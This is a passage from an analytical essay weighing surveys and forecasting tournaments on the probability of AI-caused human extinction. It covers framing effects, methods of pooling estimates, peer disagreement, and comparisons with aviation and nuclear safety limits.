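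The reply about whole numbers is evidence against the idea that respondents had a tiny probability in mind and wrote it down badly. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, in which people have no number in mind until the question suggests a range. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a related problem in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but they give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking about extinction may therefore raise the estimate whatever format the question uses.

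Ignorance can also raise an estimate. Titotal imagines a man who is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. He knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent confident that there won't be one, and answers 5 percent. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. Some ESPAI respondents may have reasoned the same way, and their answers would look the same as those of people who had good grounds for 5 percent.

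None of this makes 1 in 30 million a better estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why nobody should take such tiny probabilities at face value. If A stands for "the argument for safety is sound" and X for the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure of their reasons for dismissing the danger, and would put the risk at 1 percent if those reasons were wrong. The chance that they are wrong adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to their overall estimate, which is already 300 times the graduates' median of 1 in 30 million. An answer as low as that median requires a certainty about future technology that hardly anyone could justify. The "1 in x" format also matters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers often judge such figures by the size of the denominator and so mistake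 the less likely of two outcomes for the more likely one.

The experiment gives strong reason to distrust the 5 percent as a measurement. It shows that a percentage given in a short survey may depend heavily on how the question is asked, though it doesn't show that the researchers' real credence is minuscule. A direct test would be to ask a random half of the next ESPAI sample to answer in the 1-in-X format.

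### Guesses without analysis

Dietterich, who refused to take part, told Scientific American that he doesn't think most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey doesn't require them to back up their predictions. He also objected that many questions are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, because respondents must assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He thinks the survey encourages baseless speculation because it doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when it would exist. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face criticised the choice of venues for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

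The objection about assumptions doesn't apply to the general version of the extinction question, which had the same median in 2023 as the older question, 5 percent. The questionnaire also covers risks other than catastrophe, and half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and the empowerment of authoritarian rulers before they saw any mention of extinction. Mitchell's point about venues is fair, but adding two specialised conferences to the six large venues would probably not change the median much. The addition would matter more to someone who wanted the opinion of people who study harm from AI, a group the survey wasn't designed to isolate.

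Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. A question that doesn't specify a mechanism lets respondents count every route to disaster they consider possible, as a total probability should. But respondents who have to describe a route might find that they can't think of a convincing one, or that there are more than they had assumed. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk through their reasoning aloud, which can show whether respondents understood a question but not whether they analysed it.

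Dietterich is right that the answers are guesses. The introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that many questions involve substantial uncertainty and asks respondents to "just give us your current best guesses". The respondents know how AI systems work, which helps them judge what such systems might do, but helps much less in judging how governments, armies and markets would respond.

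Critics also doubt that researchers take their own answers seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom a reported 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5 percent because the two questions are different. A researcher who considers AI-generated misinformation certain and extinction 5 percent likely can name misinformation as the main worry because it is already here, and still object to a 5 percent chance of extinction.

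Non-response, which critics hold against ESPAI, is a bigger problem for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 percent and notes that the team excluded about a fifth of completed surveys. Grace runs ESPAI and so isn't neutral, but the worst-case bounds don't depend on her judgment. Because 96 percent of the invited researchers didn't respond, the share who would name existential risk first could be almost anything, so anyone who dismisses ESPAI over non-response has to dismiss this result too.

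If the 3 percent is roughly right, it undermines a popular reading of ESPAI, that researchers dread what they are building. Most of them apparently consider extinction a real possibility but don't think about it much. They may judge the risk small, or they may see it as remote and outside their job, and a ranking of worries can't show which.

### No method and no track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all such estimates, however carefully collected. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they point out that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence rather than adopt the number. They know of three ways a forecaster can persuade a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

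Inductive estimates start from past cases. For car insurance, the choice of comparison group might change the result by 20 percent or so. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can't use any of these to learn the main things they would need to know, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

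Deductive estimates start from a reliable model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts. Asteroid researchers can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would match the brain's. Even if that assumption held, the estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

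That leaves subjective probability, a number based on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave for their forecasts, and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligence, with no quantitative models of the outcome. Forecasters in other fields can answer such criticism by pointing to a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

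In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 percent, so if the true chance is 1 in a million, G says 1 in 100. F is better by construction. The question is how many events they must forecast for F to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score.

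Two common scoring rules are the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. G's floor, ε = 0.01, affects only one event in a hundred, and even then it worsens G's score very little. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is of the order of ε², or 0.0001, on the logarithmic score and ε³, or 0.000001, on the Brier score. Individual scores vary much more than this through luck, with a variance of about 0.1, so the random error in an average over *N* forecasts is about √(0.1/*N*). For that error to fall well below F's advantage, *N* has to be around a hundred million on the logarithmic score and around a trillion on the Brier score, which is more forecasts than anyone will ever make.

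These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, they give identical answers 99 times out of 100 and luck affects both equally. By the same 95 percent standard, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would involve a true probability below 1 percent. That many can be enough because someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand unrelated events should expect about ten to happen. If none does, that person has almost certainly been overestimating.

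Testing people on many improbable events could in principle reveal who exaggerates small risks. But the ESPAI respondents have no track record on such events, and a good one might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an alternative called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers and has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. It depends on forecasters getting closer to the truth by working harder. Where there is little evidence to find, they may converge on the last published median instead.

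### Unverifiable or too high?

The story of F and G shows that an overestimate could go unnoticed, but not that anyone has made one, because G exaggerates only by stipulation. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons to think real estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful will readily believe it could be terrible. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can also be a sign of commitment. And the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does better to report a number near the top of their range.

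The scoring incentive can't have influenced the ESPAI respondents, because nobody scores them. The safety community's influence should also be small, since the median was 5 percent among people who had barely considered the subject. Researchers' belief in the importance of their field remains a plausible source of bias, but it could lower their estimates as well as raise them, since people also have a motive to think their life's work is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside because, in their view, whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate.

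Titotal (2026) argues in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that the highest risk estimates are likely to be exaggerated because of the "optimizer's curse". When people rank many causes by uncertain estimates, the top ones rank highly partly because they are important and partly because their estimates happened to be too high. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate for whichever danger comes first in a long list of guesses. It applies less directly to ESPAI, whose respondents estimated the risk from AI without ranking it against other dangers. Titotal also warns that the article is not rigorous science.

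Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predict that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they could reasonably be asked by how much. A commenter on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The defenders add that a number is easier to challenge than a phrase like "very unlikely", which different people understand differently, and that changes in the number are informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion began, while some commentators were still predicting that there would be none.

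The Ukraine example shows that forecasts can be useful for events without a clear set of precedents. But those forecasters could watch troop movements, and they learned within months whether they were right. For extinction by AI, the closest equivalent is a record on shorter-range questions about AI progress, which defenders want to use to decide whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are precisely defined and matter in the real world. Someone with a good record on such questions deserves more trust about what AI will soon be able to do, but still not much about whether it will kill everyone.

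*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint about missing methods by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to support them either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. It is right that a decision has to be made, but the comparison makes the AI estimates look better supported than they are. The Challenger engineers knew of damaged seals from earlier flights and could explain how cold weather would make the problem worse. Most ESPAI respondents gave a number without a comparable explanation.

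Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the survey can't show that the risk is 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 20 percent. But their stronger conclusion, that policymakers should ignore such surveys, follows only if the answers carry no information.

### Evidence against confident safety

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, defends a more modest use of the answers. She argues that the survey shows some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, even if every number in it is a rough guess. People have often assumed that nobody in the field is worried, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true.

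The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had the AAAI poll 193 of its fellows on when superintelligence would arrive, for a 2016 article in MIT Technology Review. Most were expected to choose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni took such answers as evidence that experts saw no threat. A reply in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the poll question was about dates, not danger. He could have used the same answers to write that "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Researchers who answered a question about danger in ESPAI that year gave a median 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

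The survey shows that many AI researchers are not confident AI is safe, even though some invitees didn't respond. Half of the 2,778 people who answered in 2023, nearly 1,400 published AI researchers, gave the disaster a chance of at least 5 percent, and that is true whatever the other invitees think. Their lack of a method doesn't undermine this evidence, because anyone confident that AI is safe would need a method too. Only the framing objection could undermine it. If those same researchers would have written "1 in 30 million" in a different format, they were confident of safety and the percentages hid it. Grace's evidence that people who have thought longest about the subject give no lower answers makes this unlikely for the group as a whole.

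Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this use. They write in AI as Normal Technology that such estimates mostly signal that some experts consider the risk significant, and add, "If that's all they are, so be it". But they doubt whether numbers are a good signal, since people interpret them so differently. Lina Khan, for example, called herself a techno-optimist when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

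Used this way, the survey supports a weak form of premise 2. It gives outsiders a reason to reject confident assurances of safety and to take the danger seriously enough to investigate, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to adopt 5 percent as their own estimate. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich, who refused to fill in her survey, also wants more analysis, and calls for funding research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

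## Turning the answers into one probability to act on

Deference means moving one's own credence towards that of people thought better placed to judge. Someone who wants to defer on AI has to choose whom to follow, combine their answers into one number, and decide how far to trust it. Copying the ESPAI median of 5 or 10 percent isn't enough, because other well-informed groups have given much lower figures and the answers within each group vary widely.

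### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various global disasters. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and the others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons, debated them in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. They therefore put in far more work than respondents to a sixteen-minute survey. Rose Hadshar and the institute summarised the AI results.

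The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has answered regular rounds of questions since June 2025. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the round that closed in June 2026. The table shows medians from both projects, with the number of tournament forecasters in brackets. "Extinction" means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means that it kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

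| Who answered | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (88) | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts (29) | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters (88) | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts (30) | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is slow | Catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
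| Panel experts, if AI progress is rapid | Catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The ESPAI median of 5 percent is thirteen times as high, but that comparison exaggerates the disagreement because ESPAI also counts permanent disempowerment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out how hard it is to get the population below 5,000, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most disasters. A superforecaster could, without contradiction, put extinction at 0.38 percent and AI taking permanent control while humanity survives at a much higher probability, an outcome the tournament medians do not cover.

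The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent when no scenario is specified. That falls between the two tournament groups' estimates in 2022, which were 0.73 percent for the superforecasters and 5 percent for the AI experts. The panel's estimates depend heavily on how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the panel's median for 2100 is five times as high as in the slow scenario. Anyone who defers to the panel therefore still needs a forecast of AI progress.

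Superforecasters also think AI is likely to cause serious harm. In the same round, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62 percent. The tournament groups may therefore disagree mostly about how likely a serious accident is to grow into a global disaster.

### What each group is expert in

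AI researchers understand how the systems work and what might soon be possible. Superforecasters are good at weighing mixed evidence and turning it into a sensible probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy lasts over several years, but that evidence comes from geopolitics. Neither skill makes someone an expert in how a technology that doesn't exist yet might end human civilisation. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-range events that can stand in for the long-range outcome are hard to find.

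The tournament's experts were also an unusual sample. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42 percent of the experts but only 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Another commenter notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been the ones who found the subject most pressing. According to the announcement, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Part of the disagreement is therefore probably about how dangerous the world is in general, which knowledge of AI would do little to settle.

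The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 2022 forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by then, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

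These scores don't show who is right about extinction. The institute found no meaningful correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk. But the superforecasters' error about AI progress still matters, because their low estimate of the danger depended partly on doubting that powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour at low cost would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports how the medians for extinction changed:

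| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, assuming such AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming such AI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row and just over twice theirs in the last. The follow-up survey did not define extinction precisely, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, someone who trusts only superforecasters but is confident that such AI is coming by 2070 has more reason to start from 1 percent than from 0.38 percent.

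Another result favours lower numbers. The tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, and those who did this best were less worried. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. But the superforecasters owed their advantage on this measure to predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts, so they may know one another's opinions well without knowing more about AI.

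### Three ways to pool the answers

Once a group is chosen, its answers must still be combined into one number. Suppose five people answer 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 13.2 percent. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.036, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.5 percent.

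The rules react very differently to extreme answers:

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest becomes 1 in a million | Highest becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The mean is the right rule for someone who believes one of the five answers is correct but has no idea which. Each answer then has a one in five chance of being correct, so taking a fifth of each and adding the results gives 13.2 percent. The 50 percent answer contributes 10 of those 13.2 points.

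The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks about probabilities as ratios, so that the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 counts for about as much as that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. It also gives the same result whether one pools before or after new evidence arrives. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds of disaster, the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the order matters. Doubling the odds after pooling raises 13.2 percent to 23.4 percent, while doubling each person's odds before averaging gives 19.3 percent.

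The median is useful when some extreme answers may be careless or meant to send a message. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. Those were short-range questions, though, so the result may not carry over to extinction.

Because the geometric mean multiplies everyone's odds together, a single answer of zero makes the result zero, even if a thousand other people say 50 percent. A single answer of 100 percent has infinite odds and makes the result infinite, and if both answers occur, the result is undefined. Real surveys contain such answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90 percent of answers to the general version of the 2023 ESPAI question ran from 0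 to 70 percent, so at least about one in twenty respondents entered zero.

An analyst can replace the zeros with a small positive number, but has to invent it. If 5 percent of the answers are zeros, replacing them with 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000 lowers the pooled odds by about 30 percent. Nobody knows which number is closer to what the respondents meant, since a person who writes 0 in a short survey may only mean "less than 1 percent".

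With just two estimates, the choice of rule makes less difference. Someone who gives equal weight to the tournament's AI experts (3 percent) and superforecasters (0.38 percent) gets 1.7 percent from the mean and 1.1 percent from the geometric mean of odds. Using only one group's estimate would change the result far more.

### Why many answers may count as few

Pooling estimates improves accuracy when people make different mistakes, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. It doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If ten newspapers print a false story from the same news agency, reading all ten provides no more evidence than reading one. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to ESPAI in "AI as Normal Technology". They doubt that combining forecasts improves accuracy when most forecasters may have the same biases.

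A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that all respondents are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* answers is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version of the question. If ρ is 0.1, their answers are worth about as much as 10 independent ones, and surveying a million more researchers would not raise that above 10. If ρ is 0.01, they are worth about 93. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero. AI researchers have similar training, follow the same news, and have often heard the same few arguments from the same prominent people. Some also know the results of earlier surveys.

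Language models are an extreme case of estimates that may share a source. Julian Kauk put the ESPAI question to 241 of them and got closely matching answers, with a median of 10 percent. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgements and probably echo published polls in the models' training data. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources came up in 18 percent of the models' explanations. Treating the models as 241 additional estimates may therefore count the same human answers again.

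The same caution applies to the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a set of forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute generates with advanced AI models. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. The set also includes forecasts about much smaller losses, which Harford considers an advantage because people can observe such losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. Until those forecasts have been checked against events, close agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right.

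If most researchers worry because they have all heard the same good argument, they are right to worry, even though their answers share a source. But the support for their worry then comes from that argument, and a thousand people repeating it don't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

### How far distrust can lower the number

Someone with serious doubts about the survey can build them into the estimate. Let *w* be the chance that the survey is informative, in which case the person would adopt its 5 percent, and let *q* be the person's estimate of the risk if it isn't. Then

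credence = *w* × 5% + (1 − *w*) × *q*.

A sceptic might give the survey only a one in five chance of being informative (*w* = 0.2) and otherwise put the risk at 1 in 10,000 (*q* = 0.01 percent). The sceptic's credence is then 1 percent plus 0.008 percent, or about 1 percent. If the sceptic lowers *w* to 0.01, the credence is still about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

Under this formula, moderate distrust of the survey cannot make the risk negligible, because the first term sets a floor even if *q* is zero. To get below 1 in 10,000, a sceptic has to put *w*, the chance that the survey is informative, below 1 in 500. To get below one in a million, *w* has to be below 1 in 50,000. Evidence of framing effects and casual answers is a good reason to lower *w* a lot, but it's hard to see how it could justify that much confidence that the researchers' judgement is worthless.

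Critics can reply that *w* and *q* are guesses. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. So the 1 percent in the example is no more reliable than the two numbers behind it. This is correct, but it doesn't favour a low estimate, because a critic who wants a negligible result also has to guess at *w*, and has to be far more certain of that guess.

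A stronger objection is that the formula would lend weight to almost any alarming claim. With *w* = 0.01, it turns Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary 80 percent forecast of an alien landing into a credence of at least 0.8 percent, which is absurd. *w* should be far below 0.01 for forecasters who have no way of knowing about aliens. So a tiny *w* is sometimes justified, and whether it is for AI researchers depends on whether they know anything relevant. They have more evidence than the alien forecasters, since the technology exists and they can study how it behaves. The case for a substantial *w* has to rest on facts like these about AI and its researchers, because the formula doesn't determine *w*.

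The formula also treats the survey as either right or worthless. Someone might think the answers carry real information but that the percentage format makes them ten times too high. That person would use 0.5 percent even in the informative case, and with *w* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.01 percent would get about 0.11 percent. This matters because the survey's worst problems may systematically exaggerate the answers rather than just add random noise.

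Finally, the floor depends on treating *w* as a probability. A person could instead treat it as a weight for combining two advisers' estimates. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, with one-fifth of the weight on the survey's 5 percent and four-fifths on the 1 in 10,000 estimate, gives about 0.035 percent, almost thirty times lower than the 1 percent above. The floor holds for someone who means "there is a one in five chance that I should believe 5 percent", but many people who say they give the survey a little weight may not mean anything so definite.

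### Deferring to people who disagree

Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask how people should respond when someone equally well informed and good at reasoning reaches a different conclusion. In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen holds that both should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own, because it would be arbitrary for either to assume the other made the mistake.

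The case for deference on AI is similar. An outsider who can't tell whether AI experts or superforecasters are better judges of extinction has no good reason to side entirely with either group, or to keep a personal guess far outside the range of both. This also applies to people who are very worried. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, previously put the chance of extinction by AI at 33 percent, eleven times the estimate of the tournament's AI experts. By Christensen's reasoning, he should lower his estimate if he counts those experts as his peers.

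The tournament participants did not behave this way. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when they face little risk of being embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most convinced of the danger made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

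In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the institute traced much of the disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that people who disagree about a whole cluster of related questions may have no neutral ground for judging each other's reliability, so they may not count each other as peers. Splitting the difference is less obviously right in such a case than when two people calculate different totals for a restaurant bill.

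Another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, objects that conciliation can leave out the evidence itself. If one friend has added up the bill correctly, that is a reason to favour her answer, whatever the other got. An outsider can likewise examine the arguments before averaging the conclusions. Some tournament forecasters argued that extinction was unlikely because millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. That is a good argument against literal extinction, but it does little to show that humanity would keep control of its future. Someone estimating the risk of extinction or disempowerment should therefore give it less weight than it has in the superforecasters' median.

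Wide disagreement may also suggest that nobody knows enough to deserve deference. Geoffrey Hinton has called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added, as Harford reports, that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), arguing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She is right that answers this far apart can't all be close to the truth. But the disagreement counts against a confident low estimate as much as a high one, and Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

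Narayanan and Kapoor also object to governments using these forecasts to justify restrictions. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and that a private person may reasonably defer to a panel's median. But they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that officials must give the people they restrict reasons those people can assess. In a preface to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they add that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

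Partial deference seems the most reasonable policy for an outsider who can't show that either group is unreliable. It gives a probability between a few tenths of a percent and several percent over the century, depending on whom the outsider follows and how heavily they discount the answers. People at different points in that range may still agree on a first step. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share.

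## Comparing the number with safety limits in aviation and nuclear power

An outsider who has settled on a probability still needs premise 3, that society refuses much smaller chances of much smaller disasters. People who defend this premise usually point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have published figures for the risk they will allow. These figures come in different units, and comparing them with the survey median without converting them can exaggerate the gap by a factor of millions.

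### Aircraft: one in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". Such a condition is a fault or combination of faults that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Less serious failures may happen more often, with a limit of about one in 10 million per flight hour for one that could kill a small number of passengers.

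Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the risk from every possible fault in a design was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one in a billion flight hours.

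The FAA's limit applies to each failure condition separately, and the agency warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. A low calculated probability is not enough for approval. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers must also justify their data and assumptions, and they can't rely on a favorable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

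### American reactors: one in 10,000 per reactor-year

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told it to explain how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how it then arrived at its numbers. The policy it adopted in 1986 has two qualitative goals. Nobody should bear significant additional risk because of a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

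Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. The commission chose 0.1 percent because it thought people living near a plant would then have no special reason for concern. If accidents kill about 1 American in 2,000 each year, the objective for prompt death is about 1 in 2 million a year.

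The better-known figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year applies to severe damage to the reactor core. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed it as a goal for core melt. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, suggested the same figure in 1981, reasoning that the whole fleet should have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island only once in several decades. The NRC included the figure in a trial policy in 1983, dropped it in 1986, and restored it in 1990 as a benchmark for judging its own regulations on accident prevention.

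Core damage harms the public only if radioactive material also escapes. For a large release, the 1986 policy proposed a stricter guideline of 1 in a million per reactor-year. NRC staff spent several years trying to define "large release" and gave up in 1993. The NRC doesn't use any of these figures to decide whether to license a plant, because it concluded in 1990 that the calculations were still too uncertain. Applicants have to comply with detailed regulations instead.

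### Britain: one in 10,000 per person per year

Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), limits the risk to each person, which makes its figures easier to compare with estimates about AI. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (HSE, 1988) reports that coal-face miners, roofers and offshore oil workers faced a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year of dying at work. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers, faced a higher risk. HSE took 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that any large group of workers should have to tolerate.

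For members of the public, who haven't chosen the risk, HSE set a limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any large industrial plant. This was roughly the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. After a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for new nuclear power stations.

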